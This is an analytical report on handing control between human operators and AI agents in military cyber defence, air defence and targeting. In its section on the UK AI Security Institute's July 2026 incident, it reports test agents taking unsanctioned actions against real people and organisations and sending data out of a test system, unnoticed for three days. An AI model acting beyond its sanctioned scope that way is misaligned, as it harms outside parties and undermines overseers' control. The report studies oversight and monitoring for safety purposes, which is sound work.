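| Erase a machine | Only as far as backups allow | Lost files and evidence | Person |

Erasing a compromised machine is rarely urgent, because isolating it already stops the intruder from using it to reach other machines. An agent can therefore isolate the machine at once, since this can be undone, and leave the irreversible step of erasing it to a person.

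A simple calculation shows when an agent should isolate a machine before asking. Suppose an analyst always reaches the right answer, T minutes after the alert, and p is the probability that the intrusion is real. If the agent acts first and the alert is false, the mistake costs c per minute until the analyst reverses it. If the agent waits and the intrusion is real, the intruder does damage s per minute. Acting first is better if psT > (1 − p)cT, which simplifies to

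p > c/(c + s)

Both kinds of harm last until the analyst answers, so the analyst's response time cancels out and the agent only has to compare the two rates of harm.

| Machine (all numbers invented) | Cost of wrong isolation per minute | Intruder's damage per minute | Isolate first if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Flight-planning computer, no mission under way | 2 | 8 | 20% |
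| The same computer during a mission | 24 | 8 | 75% |

The last two rows involve the same flight-planning computer and the same reconnection time, but differ in how much the base depends on the computer. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) explains that commanders cannot fight at speed if someone disrupts the networks that move forces, control airfields or support medical care. A defender who wrongly disconnects such a network causes the same disruption as an attacker would.

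Some of that harm is permanent. If disconnecting the computer immediately aborts a mission, at a fixed loss F, the condition becomes

p > (F + cT)/(F + cT + sT)

With F = 100 and the other numbers for a mission under way, the agent should act first only above 94% if the analyst answers within a minute, but above 78% if the answer takes 20 minutes. A faster answer now strengthens the case for asking first.

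Waiting can also be dangerous. If the intruder can alter the flight plans, the damage might be 72 per minute instead of 8, which would lower the threshold from 75% to 25%, ignoring the fixed loss. The commander could partly avoid this choice by preparing a standby computer and allowing the agent to isolate the main one once the standby is running. The agent would also need an up-to-date list of which computers matter to which missions, but Mohsin and colleagues report that organisations' inventories of their machines are often incomplete.

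The value of p is hard to know. Mohsin and colleagues give estimates that up to 80% or even 99% of alerts are false. If 80% are false, isolating every laptop that raises an alert passes the 10% test in the table, but if 99% are false, it fails badly. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports that the prototype of one monitoring tool detected 87% of malicious activity, but a detection rate alone doesn't show how many alerts are false. For example, if one event in a thousand is malicious, and the software catches 90% of malicious events but also flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 8% of its alerts are real.

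An attacker could also exploit a rule for automatic isolation by faking signs of an intrusion on the flight-planning computer, so that the base's own agent disconnects it. Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour would contain the damage, but it would help an attacker who really had reached many machines. Attackers can also target the agents themselves. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber arm, warned in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) that if enemies attack the Army's agents, "now we're exposed".

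### How US Army Cyber Command extends an agent's authority

US Army Cyber Command operates and defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy networks. In April 2026 it set up a team of about ten people, Task Force Lexington, to build AI agents. By August, the command had 17 groups of agents searching the Defense Department's network for threats every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026).

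Each agent has a defined work role, as a soldier would. A host analyst, for example, examines individual computers. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that an agent must pass a job qualification before it goes on supervised missions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described the next steps at a conference on 12 October 2026. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that people watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which of these tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. For now, Eubank said, all work is "safeguarded human-in-the-loop".

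Under the definition above, that would mean a person approves every action before the agent takes it. The public accounts are less clear. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that the agents check in with the human team daily and that people check their work and retrain them if necessary. A daily check can find mistakes and improve the agent, but it can't stop an action the agent has already completed. The difference between daily checks and prior approval hardly matters if the agents only read data and write reports, but it would matter a great deal once they could isolate machines.

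It may be some time before AI agents are allowed to act. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the Army is still working out which responses agents may carry out, and that Eubank asks whether "we as humans" are ready to let them act. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber tools, so it does not answer his question.

The board grants an agent authority in advance, after people have watched it for days or weeks. The board's vote is not a handover, because it transfers no control over a live action. A handover during an attack takes seconds and transfers control over actions that are about to happen. Suppose the board decides in October that an agent may isolate ordinary laptops whenever fifty machines raise alerts within ten minutes. The agent gains that control only when the alerts reach this threshold, one night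 in December. The board would have based its decision mostly on how the agent handled routine tasks, though, and an agent that does these well may still do badly against an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

The command is also considering a broader change that could give agents more autonomy in wartime than in peacetime. Earlier in 2026, executives from 14 technology companies took part in an Army wargame about repeated salvos of AI-driven attacks. Eubank's staff then began work on a "risk continuum" for this change, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The wargame was a seminar with a prewritten scenario, so it shows what worries the Army but does not measure how fast such attacks would be.

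The Army has started to buy software for handovers during an attack. Project Griffin is meant to respond to attacks together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", the Army's cyber adviser Brandon Pugh said in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. DefenseScoop describes requirements covering seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to patches. Administrators must be able to set a confidence threshold for each level of response, stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds using a master switch, and undo commands already carried out. Undoing a command could reconnect a flight-planning computer, but it would not rescue a mission that had already failed. The project is still in development. Amazon Web Services and WWT won places in a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army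 Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. This is the command's own claim, and Ceder's report of it does not name the task, count the agent's errors or include the time people spent checking the result. Even if the claim is accurate, it concerns a long piece of analysis and does not show how well an agent and an analyst would share control during an attack.

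### Tests with analysts and simulated networks

Agents often summarise an incident for the person who has to take over, so a good handover depends partly on the quality of the summary. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper about an AI assistant that researchers deployed in a working operations centre, describes an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by software alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and software worked together, the summaries were more readable and consistent, and could take the analysts less effort. The experiment did not test the response to incidents.

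Mohsin and colleagues tested a language-model assistant, the AI-Avatar, in a simulated operations centre. They report that it reduced analysts' workload and alert fatigue (exhaustion from too many alerts) and improved the coordination of responses. These results do not show how quickly an analyst could take over from the assistant. Its developers had trained it for two years with wargames and exercises, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar network.

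The system described in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) takes a median of 6.33 seconds to show the analyst a recommendation and explanation after the first warning. This excludes the time the analyst needs to read, check and approve the recommendation. Writing the explanation takes about 3.8 of the 6.33 seconds. An agent that acted first and explained afterwards could save that time, but the analyst would learn the reason only after the action. The researchers tested the system's detection on eight days of recorded network data that included staged attacks, so the attackers could not change tactics when the defence responded. They compared the results with published results for other methods on the same data.

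Research on fully autonomous defence mostly uses simulated networks. A popular one, CAGE 2, has 13 computers in three sections. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a defending agent there observes four bits of information about each computer, enough to distinguish 16 states. These bits leave out much of what an analyst at the airbase would want to know, such as whether a crew needs the computer before its next flight. The later CAGE 4 has several defending agents with limited communication between them. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first work to use language models there alongside agents trained by trial and error. The CAGE competitions rank entries by the total reward the software earns in the simulation, so a high score doesn't show that a person could take over from the software.

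Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point find that agents trained by trial and error are good at choosing containment actions quickly but struggle with context and unfamiliar networks. This finding supports letting agents isolate ordinary laptops while people decide whether to isolate computers that missions depend on. It also means an agent may perform worst on a network that an attack has just changed.

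In everyday work, analysts seem to use language models mainly for advice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a field study in which 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. Answering a query does not give the model control over the network. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* welcomed the time senior staff save when juniors ask the software instead of them. But the juniors may learn less that way, and some of them will later have to take over when the software fails.

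### How long it took to stop the agents in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regained control of its test agents in July 2026 within an hour of an alert. The institute was testing how well AI agents solve cyber-security challenges, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within minutes the evaluation team began reviewing what the agent had done. Staff ended all the runs, isolated the relevant machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

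The hour is counted from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Noticing it therefore took far longer than stopping it, and a faster stop button would have shortened only the last hour. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nothing had been built to watch this evaluation as it ran. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

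The institute could also end every run without harming anyone, because nobody depended on the agents' work. The airbase could not do that during an attack, so its analysts, like the gun crew, would need a fallback. They might also have to keep some automatic blocks in place even after they stopped trusting the agent that set them.

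## What flexible handover has been shown to gain

Handovers take time, can leave people unsure who has control, and require a crew that can still do the work without the software. They are worthwhile only if they achieve more than a simpler arrangement would, such as keeping the airbase's guns on approval or on automatic for the whole attack. Researchers and officials claim five benefits, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

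### Five claimed benefits

The most common claim is a faster response. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, write that AI helps operators make informed decisions more quickly when split seconds count, but their paper is a literature review and a proposed framework, not an experiment. US Army Cyber Command's claim about six months of work done in two days is also about speed. Supporting such claims requires timing the whole response, from the event to a correct and completed action, including the time a person spends checking the software's output or taking over from it.

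The evidence for lower workload is stronger. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 in industrial settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Researchers usually ask people to rate their workload, but a single rating for a whole mission can hide one very hard minute just after control returns to them. Researchers would need to measure that minute separately.

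A third claim is that one operator can manage more systems. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, report the Defense Science Board's view that autonomy is particularly useful to someone who handles many machines. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs its operator for 30. On paper, one operator can manage

(90 + 30) / 30 = 4 drones

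This works only if the drones need attention at different times. If each drone needs attention a quarter of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the four will need it simultaneously about 26% of the time. Barnes and colleagues object that such figures are useful only when the demands are predictable, which they often aren't in combat. A good test would therefore add drones, let several need help simultaneously, and record when missions begin to fail.

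Supporters of pre-authorisation also claim that a machine can carry on after it loses its link to the operator. Testers could check this by cutting the link at random moments and comparing the machine with one that stops when the link is lost. They would have to count attacks on the wrong target as well as hits on the right one. In the United States, a 2012 directive quoted by Barnes and colleagues limits this benefit, because it does not allow a semi-autonomous weapon that has lost contact to choose targets that no authorised operator had selected.

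The last claim is that people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. Barnes and colleagues expect people to know more about political consequences and changing aims, while software may have precise methods for technical problems. To test this, researchers must compare the pair with the better of the two working alone. If the software is right in 90% of cases, the person in 80% and the pair in 86%, the software has helped the person, but the pair is still less accurate than the software alone.

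*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes an earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies in which human–AI pairs, on average, did not outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. The paper argues that this result is too pessimistic because the experiments took too little account of how people learn. That may be true of military crews, who train together for months. But a crew can learn from its software's errors only if it finds out about them, and in war it often doesn't.

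### Experiments that compare flexible and fixed control

A fixed division of work could produce each of these five benefits, so an experiment has to compare flexible control with fixed automation as well as with no automation.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) made that comparison in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 each completed twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They had to identify 20 targets filmed by a drone, with six seconds for each, and direct a ground robot whenever it stopped. They also answered radio calls and pressed a key when they noticed an icon move on their map. In a preliminary experiment, 16 other people noticed only 13% of the icon movements that happened while another part of the screen was flashing.

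The missions had three versions. In one, participants worked without help. In another, software took over identifying targets halfway through, whatever the participant was doing. In the third, adaptive version, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four icon movements.

| Result | No automation | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
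|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The workload ratings cover whole missions, and the other results cover only the second half. Adaptive automation did best on every measure, although its lead over fixed automation on the questions was not statistically significant. The paper gives two different figures, 54% and 34%, for how much adaptive automation improved the noticing of icons compared with fixed automation. The percentages in the table imply about 35%.

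It is hard to see how the trigger could have caused this lead, because the two versions were the same for nearly everyone. Under high workload, every participant in the adaptive version did badly enough to receive the software. Under low workload, three did not receive it in their first mission and one did not in the second. The software therefore came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment and for the same task as in the fixed version. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the gain to the trigger's sensitivity to individual differences, but they also report the same results after leaving out the participants who did not receive the software in a low-workload mission. The lead could be due to chance, or participants may have worked differently if they noticed that help depended on their performance.

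The experiment is much stronger evidence that having help is useful than that timing it well is. It also tested handover in only one direction, because the software stayed on until the end of the mission. The results therefore don't show how much attention or time people would have lost in taking the work back.

Other researchers have reported gains too. De Greef and Arciszewski cite seven publications from 1995 to 2006 as evidence of better performance, lower workload, better awareness of the situation and better-preserved skills. In a report for the US military, the contractor Perceptronics Solutions (2007) called the advantage over fixed automation "well documented", but acknowledged that little research had been done on people who supervise uncrewed vehicles. Parasuraman was an author of the work Perceptronics cited and of at least two of the seven publications, so these endorsements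 are not fully independent of the 2009 paper.

In the STAR-SKY flight-simulator tests described earlier, most of the improvement came with an ordinary autopilot. As in 2009, the gain from having automation is clearer than the gain from a good rule for when to switch it on.

A good fixed division of tasks may also make some handovers unnecessary. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual targeting with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release of the weapon, so the pilot never had to take back the decision to fire. Participants made larger tracking errors in manual mode than with either kind of automation, but they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that pilots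 should keep control over the final release.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force held three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first took place in Las Vegas in April. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, software developers worked beside military personnel for two weeks and built prototypes to speed up decisions in fast-moving battles.

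In the second experiment, in August, people and software had to plan how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports results that Major General Robert Claude presented at a conference. Staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The article's claim that the AI was roughly 400 times faster compares the time per plan, which was 320 seconds for staff and 0.8 for the AI. But Claude added that the AI's plans were not necessarily all workable.

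Official accounts were more enthusiastic. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with a press release in which a colonel said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". According to the Pentagon, the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer would need 50 minutes to look at 300 solutions for ten seconds each, so the software would also have to rank them, and its ranking would influence the choice. The Pentagon also said that another tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and claimed that one adjustment to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

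The third experiment covered a wider range of problems, including protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that the AI produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the people's. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force's evaluation of the plans found that at least one AI tool made fewer errors than the people did.

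These results are impressive, but the 97% and 48% figures compare the best tool with typical human performance. A fairer comparison would use the best human team or an average tool. The Air Force also organised the experiment, supported the technology and judged the plans. Its officers can recognise a workable plan, but their scores would be more convincing if they had not known which plans came from software and if outsiders had repeated the scoring.

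Above all, the reported scores compare two ways of producing a plan, not flexible control with fixed control. If the software proposed plans and a person approved them in every battle, the gain in speed would be the same, even though the authority to act never moved. To show that handovers help, the Air Force would have to let some teams hand the choice of plan to the software under pressure and take it back later, then compare them with teams whose division of work never changed.

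### Better routine work, worse failures

The main drawback of automation appears when it stops working. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, covering 18 studies. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload while it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

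The meta-analysis measured the effect with a rank correlation, where 1 means that more automation always went with better results and −1 means that it always went with worse ones. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to resume the work by hand. The correlation for situation awareness was −0.29. These values describe how consistently results changed with more automation, but not by how much.

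The effect was much stronger where automation selected actions as well as analysing information. For experiments of this kind, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for failures, although the second value appears to rest on only two experiments. At the airbase, automation starts selecting actions when the commander switches the guns to automatic fire. If the pattern holds there, switching helps the crew most in routine work but leaves them least prepared for a failure.

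In Jamieson and Skraaning's (2020) study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different amounts of automation. Their awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and the study did not find the expected fall in performance after a failure or the expected effect on workload. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from one may not predict the other.

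Wickens and colleagues reply that the two bodies of research examined different failures. In the control-room research, a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system failed to close, while the software that guided operators through their procedures kept working. Software that helps people manage faults may well be useful when the fault is somewhere else. The lumberjack effect concerns a failure of the software itself, such as recommending a wrong step.

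At the airbase, more automation probably helps the crew respond if one gun jams while the software still tracks every drone correctly. But if the software classes a friendly helicopter as a drone, the crew has to notice a mistake in the information it relies on. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 faced this second kind of failure.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues also object that the control-room study had eight crews in each order of conditions, which may be too few to detect a difference, and that it did not measure routine performance. Its awareness test asked which measurements were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues are defending their own theory, but they concede that their meta-analysis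 lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they consider the question open in those settings.

Other evidence also counts against a simple rule. One of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis, about planning routes for drones, conflicted with the predicted pattern. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that, in a complex control environment, perceived workload fell with more automation, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But a disruption in the work is again different from a failure of the automation.

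All these studies compare fixed amounts of automation. In principle, flexible control could make a software failure less harmful, because people would do the work themselves in quiet periods and stay in practice. It could also make a failure more harmful, because the software would be in control during the heaviest attacks, when a person has the least time to catch up. To find out which effect is larger, an experiment would have to make the software fail during a handover period.

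### The USS Vincennes

Human control can fail too. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew detected an aircraft that had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with military and civilian traffic. It was Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter, and crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed everyone on board.

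The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew misread the data. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the crew believed software that was wrong. Better displays might have helped the Vincennes crew, who had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

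The captain made the decision, so a human was in the loop. A fair comparison therefore tests whole arrangements against the same attacks, including each one's software, crew, displays, training and rules for changing control.

An invented example shows why the result may depend on how often the software fails.

| Arrangement (all numbers invented) | Correct when the software works | Correct when the software fails |
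|---|---|---|
| A person makes every decision without the software | 80% | 80% |
| The software makes every decision | 95% | 40% |
| Control moves between them | 92% | 60% |

If f is the share of cases in which the software fails, the software alone is correct in (95 − 55f)% of cases and the flexible arrangement in (92 − 32f)%. The software alone is best if it fails in fewer than 13% of cases. The flexible arrangement is best between 13% and 37.5%, and the person is best above that.

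Full automation would always do better than the person here in a trial that measured only routine work, and worse in one that measured only failures. The enemy can raise the failure rate with a new decoy. These percentages also give all mistakes equal weight, although shooting down an airliner is far worse than missing one small drone.

### What a convincing trial would measure

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a promise can be kept. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions on which those practices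 depend.

Richard and colleagues divide the case for a system into a claim, the evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that the airbase's software recognises friendly helicopters, and the evidence might be 500 correct identifications in tests. The argument is then the reason to expect similar results in an attack. With AI agents, the argument is the weak part, because they choose their own sources and tools, keep a memory between tasks and may delegate work to other agents. An agent that has accumulated new memories since it passed the test can behave differently, even if nobody has updated it.

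Small errors can also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 20 independent steps without an error in about 82% of its runs (0.99²⁰). In practice, each step uses the result of the previous one, so the steps are not independent, and testers have to repeat whole missions and record how much the outcome varies. They also have to check how the agent reached each outcome, since it can reach a good plan through a wrong identification that happens not to matter in that run.

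Richard and colleagues do not assess methods for testing human supervision, leaving that to research with human subjects. The experiments described above suggest that such research could put three groups of crews through matched simulated attacks, one under human approval, one under fixed automation and one under flexible control. A fourth group should receive automation for as long as the flexible group does, but on a schedule copied from another crew's mission. If the flexible group did no better than the fourth, the benefit would come from the amount of automation, not its timing. The 2009 experiment could not separate the effects of amount and timing.

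The trial should record the following for each arrangement:

- the time from the first warning to a correct and completed response, including any takeover
- the attackers that got through and the friendly or civilian objects that the crew or the software fired at
- workload and understanding of the situation, both during automation and in the first minute after control returns
- how often control changed, and how often somebody was wrong about who had it
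- how the crew performed after the software gave a confident wrong answer

Rare failures are the hardest to test for. If a system completes n independent runs without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 faultless runs. Software-only tests could complete that many overnight, but no army will put crews through 3,000 full exercises.

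Testers could use software runs to estimate how often the classifier makes a serious mistake, and exercises with planted mistakes to estimate how often crews fail to catch one. If the software makes such a mistake in one case in 1,000 and crews miss 30% of them, a serious mistake goes uncaught in about three cases in 10,000. If 60 crews each faced one planted mistake and 30% missed it, the true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from roughly 18% to 42%. The mistakes also have to come as a surprise, because a crew that expects one in every exercise will check much more carefully than a crew that has had dozens of quiet nights.

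The results of the software runs apply only to the version and conditions tested. Richard and colleagues think narrow claims, such as one limited to a single kind of mission, can still be defended if testing methods mature. They propose that approval should expire under conditions set in advance, and that a named owner should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. At the airbase, a new classifier or an unfamiliar type of drone could suspend permission for automatic fire until the crew had repeated the relevant tests.

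## Finding the decision in AI-assisted targeting

A planned strike on a building allows more time than air defence, where crews respond to objects already on their way. Many more people and programs also work on the target before anyone approves the attack. By then, software may have suggested the building, identified it and ranked it above hundreds of others. The commander who approves the strike may be making the decision, or may only be confirming one that developed during those earlier steps.

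A decision point is an identifiable moment when someone commits to an action and could still have chosen otherwise. The definition is hard to apply because "could have" can refer to either authority or information. A commander may have full authority to refuse a strike but no information that would give them a reason to.

### From data collection to the last chance to abort

Suppose the drones that attack the airbase come from a workshop in a town 300 kilometres away, and the air force wants to destroy the workshop. The table shows the usual steps in targeting it, with invented times.

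| Step | Who could change the outcome | What that person needs to know | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Analysts who maintain the records | Whether the use of the building has changed | Years |
| Nomination as a target | Analyst who proposes or rejects it | Which signs led the software to suggest it | Hours |
| Identification | Second analyst with other sources | What else could explain those signs | Hours |
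| Ranking | Planner | Which candidates fell to the bottom, and why | An hour |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Specialist in blast damage and local life | Who uses the building and its neighbours at that time of day | An hour |
| Choice of weapon | Weapons planner | Whether a smaller weapon or a later hour would do | Half an hour |
| Approval | Commander, with a legal adviser | How old the evidence is and who has checked it | Ten minutes |
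| Launch | Crew | Whether the order still stands | A minute |
| Last chance to abort | Crew or controller | Whether anyone has seen something new | Seconds or minutes |

The analysts who maintain the records have the most time, but they have no authority over the strike and may not know that anyone will ever attack the building. The commander can stop the strike but has only ten minutes. The crew may have only coordinates.

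An early mistake also distorts the later steps. Suppose a school moved into the workshop after the last update to the record. The specialist who estimates civilian harm still expects a few mechanics inside and gives a low estimate. The weapons planner then has no reason to wait until night, and the target looks unusually safe to strike when it reaches the commander.

Extra reviewers help only if they use different information. If three reviewers each independently catch 80% of wrong targets, all three miss only 0.8% of them (0.2³). If they all read the same outdated record, the second and third reviewers catch almost none of the wrong targets the first one missed.

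Ranking targets also limits a commander's choice. A commander who sees only the top ten of 200 candidates can reject any of the ten but can't compare them with the other 190. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue, without offering measurements, that ranking and framing by software partly determine a decision before a person sees it. Human staff have always chosen what a commander sees, but a commander can ask a staff officer why a target is on the list and notice when the officer hesitates.

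### Three places to look for the decision

The simplest view is that the commander decides at final approval. Until then nobody has committed to an attack, and a list of possible targets harms no one by itself. US doctrine fits this view. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the doctrine leaves commanders to decide whether to prioritise and strike a target, and requires them to distinguish military from civilian objects. Final approval is also the easiest moment for investigators to find, because it has a name and a time attached.

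A person near the end of a chain can sometimes correct earlier errors. In 1983, a Soviet computer reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it on. But Petrov had grounds for doubt, which a commander usually lacks when shown only a confident summary of a wrong identification.

In the second view, people make the decision earlier, when they set the limits, choose the data and fix the thresholds. *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece also by Annett and Giordano, argues that a request to approve or veto a specific strike comes far too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave few options. Asking for approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, so Annett and Giordano want people to build their preferences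 into the software beforehand.

One early setting can greatly affect how many civilian buildings are struck. In an example with invented numbers, software scores every building in a region, and staff examine those above a cut-off. An officer lowers the cut-off, which adds 600 buildings, 200 of them civilian. If later reviewers catch 90% of such mistakes, 20 civilian buildings stay on the list. The officer has made about 20 wrongful strikes likely without looking at any of the buildings. But the officer does not know which buildings will be struck, and a reviewer can still remove any particular one from the list.

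On the third view, the decision is spread across the chain. Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how militaries select targets, draws on ordinary practice to support this view. A pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb on a building without ever seeing it, using coordinates that others chose days earlier. The pilot relies on the people who identified the building, estimated the civilian harm and picked the weapon. Control was therefore distributed well before AI arrived, and looking only at the moment of release misses most of it. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines how software can shape choices about force even when a person formally makes them.

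Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes further with the idea of "distributed agency". Bode argues that agency, the ability to make choices and act, arises from the interaction between people and machines, so nobody can measure it by examining either alone. A decision-support system lets analysts search far more data than they could read, but its output leaves out context that they would need to interpret it. They then make different choices than they would have made unaided, even if the software never decides anything. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human judgement to those that leave more for the machine.

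The idea describes a networked headquarters well, where many people use many systems at once, but it is less helpful for finding what to repair. Bode recommends that militaries map their practices along the spectrum, but the brief gives no unit of measurement, so two investigators could place the same practice at different points. Also, if the decision belongs to the whole chain, each person in it can say that someone else was responsible.

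The three views partly answer different questions. Final approval shows who permitted the strike, while the earlier steps usually explain why the approver had a wrong or narrow choice. For preventing errors, a step is a useful decision point only if someone there has the authority to change what happens, the relevant information and enough time. A chain can have several such points, or none if the analysts who know about the school have no say over the strike and the commander who gives final approval does not know about it.

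### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Even an approver with enough information may not use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the software has not flagged. Bode notes research showing that this tendency grows under the pressure and stress typical of war.

Accepting a recommendation is often sensible, though. Suppose software and an analyst each classify buildings as military or civilian. The software is right in 95% of cases and the analyst in 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the software is right in about 83% of those. An analyst with no further evidence should therefore accept its answer. But if the enemy changes its methods and the software's accuracy falls to 50%, the software is right in only 20% of disagreements,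 and the analyst may keep deferring to it because nothing on the screen shows the change.

Mary Cummings examined the problem in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), using the redirection of Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight as one example. When an urgent target appears, an operator has to choose quickly which missile to redirect. A computer can help by filtering the options or recommending one. Cummings warns that people tend to disregard contradictory information, or stop looking for it, once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. A display that recommends one missile may therefore save time that the operator needed to notice a reason to choose another.

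Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to complete an aircraft identification task, in which they could receive advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence and the description of the adviser's competence also mattered.

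A short introductory course might therefore turn distrust into excessive trust. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it trained no one and only compared people who already differed in knowledge. Its participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake and no colleagues to consult.

Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Volunteers in a simulation identified people as enemy combatants or civilians, decided whether to kill them, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgement in most of these cases and performed substantially worse. Trained soldiers might resist better, but they would also have more reason to trust their equipment because their own organisation had bought and approved it.

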